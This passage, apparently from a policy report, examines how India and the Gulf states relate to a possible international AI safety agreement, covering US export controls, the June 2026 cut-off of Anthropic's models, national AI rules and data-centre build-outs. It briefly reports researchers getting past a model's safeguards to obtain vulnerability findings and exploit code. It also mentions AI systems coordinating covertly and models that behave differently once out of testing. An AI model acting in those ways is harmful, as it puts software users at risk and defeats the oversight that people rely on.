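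Buying chips gives a country less control than it seems to. An Indian company that owns its cluster can choose its own customers and training runs, which gives India real control over that cluster. But chips age quickly, and the company has to go back to the same American supplier for its next cluster. A country has full control only if it can decide what the chips compute and keep doing so against the wishes of a foreign government. By that standard, none of the emerging AI powers controls a frontier-scale cluster.

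A country that hosts a foreign-owned data centre has something to offer, since inspectors could not enter without its consent. But it has little power to act as a hold-out, because the owner's government can restrain the owner. The danger Finke describes, that an outsider reaches the limit while members hold back, comes mainly from states that own their chips and can replace them. A hosted site could also give members a false sense of security if ownership later passed to the host.

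### The US restrictions of June 2026

A country that neither trains frontier models nor downloads them has to rent access, usually from an American company. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could quickly end that access.

At first, access was widening. Anthropic had extended Mythos, its most capable model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to Winter-Levy and colleagues. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government new frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

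Anthropic describes what followed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Anthropic gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems against attack. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report.

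On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive requiring it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

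Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and a narrow bypass of this kind did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company's later tests found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese family of open-weight models. If those tests are right, the order took away a legitimate service without removing the capability that had prompted it. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result.

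The government eased the restrictions in stages, starting with Americans. On 26 June it let a selected group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

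Meanwhile OpenAI had a new model family, GPT-5.6, ready for release. At the government's request, OpenAI first previewed the models to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were, but it objected to making such a process the long-term default. OpenAI described its restraint as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026), whereas Winter-Levy and colleagues think the administration appeared to have strong-armed the company. The public release of GPT-5.6 Sol began on 9 July, after the administration approved it (Quartz, 2026).

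The Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Sobhan, citing a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters had seen, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The company also promised designated US government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

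Anthropic hopes this cooperation will offer a first template for global coordination, but so far the new commitments are to one government. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, yet the order made no exception for foreign evaluators. Skill in testing did not protect anyone's access, although the optimistic hypothesis treats it as a source of influence.

### How emerging AI powers reacted

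India's reaction is the best documented. The day after the order, Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament from the governing Bharatiya Janata Party, argued that a country of India's weight had no alternative to building sovereign AI (Prokerala, *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI*, 2026). *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes both proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year and calls to switch to open-source models. *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar) reports that the government started work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure to reduce the effect of future restrictions.

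At the same time, S. Krishnan, the most senior official in India's IT ministry, was in Washington in late June to ask for protection against abrupt cut-offs in access to AI. According to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), he argued that India could build models such as Claude into its digital infrastructure only if nobody could suddenly withdraw them. *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands* (Seth, 2026) reports that, according to the Indian government, the United States pledged continued access. The pledge came as the American-led Pax Silica initiative added new members.

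India therefore reasonably sought a promise of reliable access from Washington and began preparing in case Washington broke it. The request shows that India values reliable access, so Washington could offer it as a side payment in a safety agreement. But India has just seen access disappear within hours, so it will discount such an offer and will probably want its own chips and models before it accepts limits on them.

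Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers drew a similar lesson, calling the American power a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. Long-standing allies had much the same complaint as a non-aligned state, which is unsurprising because the order treated all foreigners alike. Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and the Gulf states also depend on American models, but much less is publicly known about their reactions to the June order, and India's response may not be typical.

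### Rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions

A country that cannot build a frontier model can still write rules for those who sell or use one. Schwab and colleagues studied such rules in the European Union and nineteen countries and territories. The sample includes eight emerging AI powers: Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa and the UAE.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites. They accepted a document if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or if it dealt with a risk specific to such models. Help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI always qualified. They then extracted every provision in four areas:

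- assessment of large-scale risks
- evaluation of models and verification of claims about them
- prohibitions, and the detection of breaches
- reporting of serious incidents

When a completed search of one area found nothing, the researchers recorded a confirmed absence so that readers would not mistake a gap in the law for missing research. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

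The search found 101 documents and 382 provisions. Sixteen jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas, or fifteen excluding subnational rules such as Dubai's. Of the provisions, 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, while ten jurisdictions have none.

Rules are weakest on evaluation and verification, where a safety agreement would most need them to be strong. Of 136 provisions in these areas, six are binding, and 90 allow or require self-assessment, usually by the organisation whose model or system is being assessed. Schwab and colleagues conclude that only the EU places binding evaluation requirements on model developers, but elsewhere they count an article of South Korea's 2025 AI law as applying to companies that build models. Either way, no emerging AI power has such a requirement in force.

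| Country | Areas addressed | Binding rules in force | Main proposal or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4 | 18 provisions in three instruments | General AI bill pending since 2023 |
| India | 4 | One instrument, on online intermediaries | No binding duty on model developers |
| Kenya | 4 | None | AI bill in committee |
| UAE | 3 | Two provisions, in a Dubai financial zone | No incident reporting |
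| Chile | 3, all in a bill | None | Bill stalled |
| Nigeria | 2, all in a bill | None | No prohibitions or incident reporting |
| Peru | 1 | A criminal statute | Nothing beyond prohibitions |
| South Africa | 0 | None | Draft policy withdrawn in April 2026 |

Brazil has more binding AI law than any other jurisdiction in the sample except the EU, but it applies to courts, election campaigns and criminals rather than to companies that train models. Brazil's National Council of Justice requires courts to assess and audit their AI systems and to report serious incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. Few other rules in the study specify both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. The general AI bill would extend duties to companies that provide AI systems, but it has been before the legislature for more than three years.

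India has twenty provisions in nine documents, including five on incident reporting, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU. Organisations that suffer an AI-assisted attack may have to tell the national computer emergency team within six hours. India has left penalties out of its planned national database of AI incidents so that firms will report more freely. These arrangements are close to what an information-sharing agreement would require, and India could join one with little new law. Joining a common testing agreement would take more, since India publishes test methods without requiring anyone to use them. Its 2025 guidelines do mention testing whether humans can stop or override a system, which the study found in only one other jurisdiction, Australia.

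Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the most demanding duties in the sample but have enacted none of them. Kenya's bill would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers, and both countries' bills would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. Like the bills pending in Brazil and Chile, they would also require AI providers to assess risks and evaluate their systems. Schwab and colleagues ask whether countries with smaller AI industries tend to be more ambitious in regulating AI, but leave the question open. Strict duties are easier to draft than to enforce. Chilean experts don't expect their country's bill to advance in its present form, because the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

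The UAE has 32 provisions, more than India, but none on incident reporting. It has ten of the sample's 24 prohibitions on what an AI system can do, as opposed to how people use it, and most of the sample's provisions meant to prevent loss of control. An international ban would cover these subjects, but the Emirati texts are mainly unenforceable ethics principles. No prohibition in the sample specifies the capability level at which it takes effect, so negotiators would have no national threshold to copy.

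Enforcement may be stronger in the UAE than the legal texts suggest. Its central bank's guidance is formally non-binding, but a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. In June 2026 the country also established a federal authority for AI and data with enforcement powers, which very few specialised AI bodies in the sample have. The study records what the texts require but does not measure whether officials act on them. It also excludes military and national security rules, which a Gulf state or India may use to address the gravest risks. The team relied on AI-assisted translation and outside experts for Arabic documents, so the Emirati results are probably less certain than the Brazilian ones.

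Schwab and colleagues warn against generalising from their sample. They also based their four areas partly on EU law, which favours countries that legislate in the European style. India's emergency-response rules only partly fit the scheme, and an equally useful system built on procurement contracts or informal pressure could appear to have almost nothing in any of the four areas.

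## India's AI plans and its position on safety

India's main attempt to depend less on foreign AI is the IndiaAI Mission, which its Cabinet approved in March 2024, two years before the June cut-off. The five-year programme has a budget of ₹104 billion, a little over $1 billion. It subsidises computing power, helps start-ups build domestic models, and funds data sets, training courses and a small safety programme.

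### Money and chips

By early 2026 little of the money had reached the Mission. The blog veda.ng, citing a parliamentary answer, reports that the agency running it had received ₹4 billion by 9 February, or 3.9% of the total. According to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), the government spent ₹0.2 billion in the first year, cut the second year's budget from ₹20 billion to ₹8 billion, and set aside ₹10 billion for the year to March 2027. Even if the Mission spends all of that, it will have used less than a fifth of its budget after three of its five years. Takshashila also puts the compute subsidies already paid at more than ₹11 billion. That is nearly three times the cash the Mission had received, so it probably includes subsidies that officials had approved but not yet paid.

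According to PIB, the government's press office, the IndiaAI Mission aimed for 10,000 chips and has reached 38,000, a total that counts chips companies have agreed to supply. Private cloud companies own most of them, and the government pays part of the bill for approved users. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* gives a much lower figure for installed chips from around mid-2025, though companies have probably installed many more since. The usage figures come from a letter to the companies, which the Economic Times reported and veda.ng cites.

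| Stage | Chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Original target | 10,000 | March 2024 |
| Promised by companies | 38,231 | August 2025 |
| Installed | About 17,300 | Around mid-2025 |
| Assigned to users | 12,638 | Reported by August 2026 |
| In use | 7,418 | Reported by August 2026 |

India has more subsidised chips than users for them. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) quotes a senior official admitting that domestic demand was too low. The government therefore plans to encourage the companies that supply the chips to rent capacity to customers anywhere in the world. It is also adding 10,000 chips and will buy five years of computing time on them in advance. Approved users can rent an H100 for about ₹140 an hour, less than $2, so price is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Strict eligibility rules may contribute to the low demand,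 and a shortage of teams that can use a large cluster probably does too, since so many Indian researchers work abroad.

### The domestic models

By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 proposals for domestic models, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Twelve are for large models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and speech, and eight are for small language models. The start-up Sarvam AI has released the largest language model ANI lists, with 105 billion parameters. Takshashila describes the funded models mainly as a way for citizens to use public services in their own languages.

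These projects are modest by frontier standards, but a strict safety agreement would still affect them. According to press reports that veda.ng cites, Sarvam was given the use of 4,096 H100 chips for six months, and the government paid 40% of the bill. At 40% of their top speed, those chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in that time. That is a quarter of California's threshold for a frontier model, but 25 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Sarvam has released more than one model, so no single training run is likely to have used the whole allocation. But the cluster is 256 times the size that the draft would allow outside monitored facilities.

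### Development first

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is responsible for the Mission and India's AI rules. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, wrote MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The committee starts from the premise that India needs AI for growth, farming, health care and education, while a few global players hold most of the computing power, data and models. One of its seven principles is that responsible innovation should come before cautionary restraint, other things being equal.

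The committee argues that India does not yet need a separate AI law. Existing statutes already cover many harms, such as using a deepfake to impersonate someone, and the committee prefers to amend them where they fall short. For example, India's ban on prenatal sex selection may need changes because AI could read medical scans to determine the sex of a foetus. Sector regulators would govern uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Companies would follow voluntary standards, some of which could become mandatory as the industry matures. The committee advises against licences and mandatory approvals unless they are necessary.

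The committee also wants evidence of harm in India to guide the rules. It says regulators should give priority to "real and present" harm, using a national database of incidents to see where it occurs. This is sensible for deepfakes or biased lending, which happen often enough to be recorded, but it works badly for a disaster that might happen only once, because the database would have no record of it until too late. The committee recommends research into future risks but would not require anyone to act on the findings.

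The guidelines list loss of control as one of six categories of risk. The committee mentions AI systems that might coordinate through covert protocols, and recommends human approval at critical decision points. It suggests automatic circuit breakers for systems that act too fast for human approval, as in high-speed trading. It also wants audit trails and regular testing in critical sectors. These are mainly duties for organisations that use AI. They would help a power company stop a faulty system, but would do less about a model that behaved well in tests and badly afterwards.

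The guidelines cover dangerous capabilities in less detail. The national security category includes cyberattacks, disinformation and autonomous weapons, but the main chapters do not list help with biological or chemical weapons. They also do not propose a capability threshold, compulsory testing of frontier models before release, or any limit on training. In December 2025 a junior minister, Jitin Prasada, told parliament that the guidelines did not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI (Lokmat Times, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*, 2025). But the guidelines are voluntary, so any legal restriction has to come from other laws.

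### The right to build, and second thoughts about a law

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, argued for domestic AI at the United Nations in September 2026. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes his defence of "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", which includes developing its own models according to national priorities. A state can use that right to accept a limit on training, so the principle does not rule out an agreement, but it makes India likely to reject one that stops everyone else from catching up with the leaders.

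The same month, IT ministry officials rejected calls for India to slow its AI push. According to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), they argued that the danger comes from frontier models and that India is not building any. That fairly describes India's work today, but it gives other countries no assurance about what India would do if it reached the frontier.

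The government has moved further on domestic regulation. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised on 8 October to publish a consultation paper on AI rules within a month, focusing on safety and deepfakes. By 23 October he thought the risks justified a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The paper had still not appeared by 6 December. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Officials may be rewriting the paper to deal with stronger models, or putting off a difficult decision.

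### The AI Safety Institute

Vaishnaw announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke design, in which universities and companies carry out projects for a central office. The guidelines would have the institute test AI systems, draft standards, advise regulators and represent India abroad.

It is unclear how much of the institute has been set up. The guidelines describe it as recently established, and the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it in March as already working. But in October Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, said it had yet to be formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The most likely explanation is that officials are running research projects under the institute's name before giving it a formal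 structure. Its headcount does not appear to be public.

Shrivastava counted 13 projects under the Mission's safety programme. The guidelines describe work such as reducing bias, protecting privacy and making models forget specific data. None of this work tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Mayank Vatsa, an AI researcher at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced any AI safety benchmarks. The budget helps explain the slow start. Figures from veda.ng imply that the safety programme gets about 0.2% of the Mission's planned spending, or roughly ₹200 million over five years. India is also not in the ten-member international testing network, although the guidelines assign the institute to represent the country there.

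### What India could offer or withhold

India's market is large enough that most developers would probably submit to safety tests to sell there. The guidelines lean against mandatory tests, but a new law could require them. India's many users would also make it a valuable source of incident reports. The IT ministry officials who opposed a pause said they were already tightening the reporting rules.

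India's most distinctive contribution to joint testing is its languages. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that the government wants its digital services to work across 22 of them. Indian testers could add Tamil or Bengali to the network's multilingual exercises and run the tests on chips that are now idle. India has plenty of engineers who could learn the work, but the government would first have to hire them.

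India's support would also make an agreement easier to defend in other developing countries, which gives India bargaining power. Shrivastava wants India and others included in the talks on AI safety that the United States and China agreed to hold after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. If the two countries settled the terms alone and then asked India to sign, it could refuse and encourage others to do the same.

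The spare chips could help foreign developers get around a limit on training, especially if the Indian companies did not have to check how customers used them. A very large training run would be difficult because ownership of the chips is divided, and American export conditions may also restrict who can use them. An agreement would still need Indian cloud companies to identify large customers. Inspectors might have more trouble with a separate cluster of 3,000 advanced chips that the government is building for "sovereign and strategic applications". This cluster resembles the kind of state facility that Coe and Vaynman expect to be hardest to inspect.

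Besides the promise of reliable access it sought in June, India has asked to join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using its restricted model to find weaknesses in important software. IT ministry secretary S. Krishnan confirmed the request in July. Access to the programme could serve as a side payment. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports Krishnan's estimate that existing models could handle 60–70% of the planned security tests. India could use a stronger model for the rest without receiving its weights.

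### Bridge or brake

Supporters of India's approach see the country as a bridge between governments that fear frontier AI and governments that fear missing out on it. Brookings notes that both China and the United States signed the declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026, although the United States had refused to sign the previous summit's statement in Paris. Some people in India also want stronger safeguards. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) call for independent checks on AI systems and tiered rules for access to them. Ravindran's view carries some weight because he led the committee that wrote the voluntary guidelines.

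The argument that India dilutes safety commitments is based on the results of the New Delhi summit. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the think tank IAPS, found that the summit's declaration did not mention frontier AI. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, companies had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. In New Delhi, companies promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages.

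India was not the main cause of this retreat, since the American delegation rejected global governance of AI outright and would probably have refused a stronger text under any host. IAPS also notes that several companies never published the safety plans they had promised in Seoul, so the practical loss at New Delhi was smaller than a comparison of the texts implies. But India had its own reasons to prefer a summit about development, and there is little sign that it pushed for more on frontier risks. It got both superpowers to join the same declaration by asking very little of either. This approach could help with information sharing or language testing, but nothing so far suggests that it would support a limit on training.

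### What strategy documents reveal

India's plans and guidelines are useful evidence of what the government wants and how it justifies its choices. They also show which offices would have to carry out an agreement. A negotiator who read them would know to offer computing power, access to models and a say in the rules, and to avoid anything that looked like a permanent ranking of countries.

India's AI guidelines are weak evidence of the terms it would finally accept, because governments rarely publish their minimum demands, since doing so would weaken their bargaining position. The lack of a position on training limits in the guidelines is also hard to interpret. The committee may have opposed such limits, or nobody may have asked India to accept one.

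The people who write a country's strategy are often not the people who negotiate for it. MeitY's committee wrote mainly for Indian companies and regulators, while the foreign ministry handles diplomacy and would have to weigh AI against trade, defence and relations with China. Opinions can also change before the documents are updated. Less than a year after the committee concluded that India did not need an AI law, the minister responsible for the guidelines argued that it did need one.

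India can also announce a strategy without fully carrying it out, as the gap between the Mission's budget and its spending shows. A treaty would require India to accept specific obligations and the burden of meeting them. Its record in nuclear and climate negotiations, where it had to decide whether to accept such obligations, is probably a better guide to how it would act than its AI plans.

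## The Gulf states' plans and the conditions attached to their chips

India has struggled to spend its AI budget, whereas the Gulf states have plenty of money and have been limited mainly by how many chips the United States would let them buy. The UAE has about 11 million people, Saudi Arabia about 35 million and Qatar about 3 million, so none of them can offer developers a market like India's. They matter to a safety agreement because of what they can host and pay for.

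### Energy, capital and speed

Cheap electricity saves a developer little compared with the price of its chips. An H100 and the equipment around it draw about 1.4 kilowatts. If power cost 5 cents a kilowatt-hour less in Abu Dhabi than in Virginia, the owner would save about $3,000 over five years, a tenth of the price of the chip. Developers benefit more from plentiful electricity than from cheap electricity, because they cannot use their chips while waiting for a grid connection. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that the UAE used to take about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, slightly less than the United States.

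The capital comes from state investors such as Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, the Qatar Investment Authority and Abu Dhabi's MGX. A few people control much of it. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, controls G42, the country's main AI company. Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, which the Public Investment Fund set up in May 2025. A government that joined a safety agreement could therefore quickly get its largest AI company to comply, but inspectors would have trouble telling a commercial data centre from a state one.

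### The campuses

The largest project is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the presidents of the UAE and the United States unveiled in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Five gigawatts would power about 3.6 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. Zanon estimates in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) that the full campus would consume power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. The campus's first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies.

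Saudi Arabia's targets have grown faster than its data centres. Nvidia described Humain's original plan as up to 500 megawatts of data-centre capacity over five years, starting with 18,000 chips. Humain now plans more than 6 gigawatts, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The programme Humain announced with Nvidia in October covers about 27,000 chips and 84 megawatts, according to Hancock's *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (2026).

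| Project | Planned size | Stage | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW | First 200 MW due by the end of 2026 | G42 and American partners |
| Humain, all sites | Over 6 GW | 84 MW programme starting in late 2026 | Humain and partners |
| Humain and xAI | At least 500 MW | Announced in November 2025 | Joint project |
| Amazon in Riyadh | Up to 150,000 chips | Announced in November 2025 | Amazon |

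Humain will need outside funding to get near 6 gigawatts. At Stargate UAE's price per gigawatt, that capacity would cost about $180 billion. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) implies that the whole company is worth about $5.3 billion.

Qatar started later. Its sovereign wealth fund created an AI company, Qai, which announced a $20 billion infrastructure venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield in December 2025.

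### Domestic models

The Gulf states have been releasing their own models since before the big campuses. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud and published it in 2023, long before the UAE had a large cluster. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so Falcon's 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens needed about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. That is nearly four times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

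More recent projects often start from a Chinese model. K2 Think, which G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released in 2025, used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Saudi Arabia already had a family of Arabic models, ALLaM, but in September 2026 Humain launched humain-m3, based on MiniMax-M3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company MiniMax. TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026) reports that Humain commissioned humain-m3 and MiniMax delivered it. *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026) reports that it has 428 billion parameters and that its makers trained it further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic.

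Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”* (2026) reports that humain-m3 averaged 89.4 on seven Arabic tests, against 87.3 for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The model uses only about 23 billion of its parameters for each token, so the Arabic training took roughly 1.4 × 10^23 operations, a seventh of the draft treaty's limit. A country could keep adapting strong Chinese models without breaching a limit on training, unless the agreement also counted the computation used to train the original model.

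Saudi Arabia is thus buying both American chips and Chinese models. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) says this keeps the kingdom at the centre of the superpowers' technology race.

### How the United States controls the chips

American export law covers advanced chips, even those made in Taiwan, because they depend on American technology. A seller needs a licence from the Commerce Department unless it has exempted the buyer. Since at least 2024, fear that China would gain access to the chips through Gulf data centres has shaped licensing for the region. That year the department began offering pre-approval to data centres there, so that shipments to trusted sites would not each need a licence (Digital Watch's *US eases AI chip exports to Middle Eastern data centres*).

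The US Commerce Department can attach conditions to export licences. In November 2025 it approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain. A training run of 10^26 operations would need fewer H100s than that, and the GB300 is faster. According to Just Security, the department required strict security and reporting, and export licences also limited Chinese companies' remote use of machines in the UAE. The conditions were partly commercial, since officials reportedly held back sales until the UAE fulfilled promises to invest in the United States.

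The US government can also choose who operates the chips. The first licences under the 2025 agreement covered only chips that American companies would operate in the UAE, and G42 got none, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. An American operator has executives, assets and customers in the United States, so the government can punish it without having to act in the UAE.

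Once the chips arrive, enforcement depends more on cooperation. The Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to stop buyers from diverting American goods. The department's strongest threat is to refuse the next shipment, which matters because chips quickly become outdated.

### The easing of July 2026

The May 2025 agreement allowed the UAE up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). But officials in Washington disagreed over the sales, and by July 2026 only a first batch had reached G42.

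On 10 July, four weeks after cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, the US government removed most of the obstacles to selling the UAE chips. The new rule is set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It moved the UAE into an export category with close American allies and let three kinds of buyer receive advanced chips without a licence:

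- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces
- eight American companies, among them Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and their subsidiaries
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027

G42 and Core42 must become American companies by that date or apply again. Saudi buyers and other firms in the UAE still need licences or individual approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, justified the change partly by citing the UAE's support in the war with Iran.

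Just Security criticised the rule for requiring almost nothing in return. The limits on Chinese remote access had been conditions of export licences, so they lapsed for buyers who no longer needed a licence. Just Security also noted the Trump family's financial ties to Sheikh Tahnoun through a cryptocurrency company. Whatever the motive, the rule removed many of the conditions that the United States had spent more than a year placing on Emirati chips.

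### The rule of 19 November 2026

Four months later the government restored the limit on Chinese access in a different legal form. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. A data centre that begins such a service after its chips arrive needs a licence at that point. Existing suppliers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

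Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies above 12 million points of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Operators have to add together the chips in linked data centres that work as one system, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting a cluster.

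The UAE's July exemption does not override controls on how a buyer uses the chips, including the November rule. G42 can therefore buy chips without a licence but needs one to rent a large number of them to a Chinese company. The threshold still allows useful work. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s could do humain-m3's Arabic training in less than a week.

The rule also requires licences for most chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government considers likely routes to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Brazil's government now needs a licence to buy chips that the Emirati armed forces can import without one.

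Further controls may follow, as Hancock reports that members of Congress are pushing chip-control bills. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require location verification for exported chips.

### War and the security of data centres

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map showing its supposed location near an air base that American troops use. Missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

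The attacks weakened the economic case for building in the Gulf. Just Security assumed a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs excluding computing equipment, and yearly war insurance of 0.5% of the investment. Under those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would earn less than one in the United States. Foreign engineers may also be harder to attract, which matters because only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there.

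Work has continued anyway. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, four people said the project will probably become a network of data centres across the UAE instead of a single campus. Officials are considering underground buildings, air defences and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

This would make a safety agreement harder to verify. Many proposals rely on large clusters being easy to see, but the UAE now has a good reason to hide or bury them. A public register of large data centres would also give Iran a list of targets. Inspectors could keep the locations secret and monitor electricity use, but the UAE would have to trust them with information that could get its data centres bombed. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts that states will refuse inspections in this situation.

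### Gulf publications on frontier risk

The UAE has published more on severe risks than most emerging AI powers, though mainly in the unenforceable ethics principles that Schwab and colleagues examined. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority published ethics principles in 2023 that sort AI systems by risk and rule out those in the highest category. These principles are guidance for organisations that build or use AI and don't set a threshold for dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

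The most specific document is the frontier safety framework that the company G42 published in 2025. It sets thresholds for two capabilities, help with biological weapons and offensive hacking, and lists safeguards to apply when a model reaches a threshold. The framework is voluntary and G42 can change it, but given who controls the company, it is some evidence of what the UAE's leaders would accept. A negotiator could reasonably ask the government to turn it into law.

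### Monitored territory or refuge

An optimist could argue that American export conditions have already done much of the preparatory work for an agreement to limit training. Such an agreement would require parties to know where large clusters are, who owns them and who uses them. The July rule names the approved owners. The November rule requires data centres to check who owns their customers, and it counts linked sites together. Extending those checks from Chinese companies to every large customer would require few new procedures.

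It would need a large change of purpose, though. Under the present rules, OpenAI or xAI could train a model of any size in Abu Dhabi without triggering the November controls, which depend on the customer's nationality and the amount of compute, not on what the model can do. The information also goes only to the United States, and China would have little reason to accept an American count of American chips as proof that American companies were keeping an agreement.

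The US government's explanations fit rivalry with China better than safety. It mentions weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, which a safety agreement would also address, but only as threats foreign adversaries might pose with American chips. Its policy toward China is also inconsistent. Since January 2026 it has considered some chip sales to China case by case, where it used to presume refusal, according to JD Supra's *BIS Revises Export Controls for Semiconductors and UAVs*. Investment and wartime loyalty seem to have influenced the treatment of the UAE at least as much as safety or rivalry with China.

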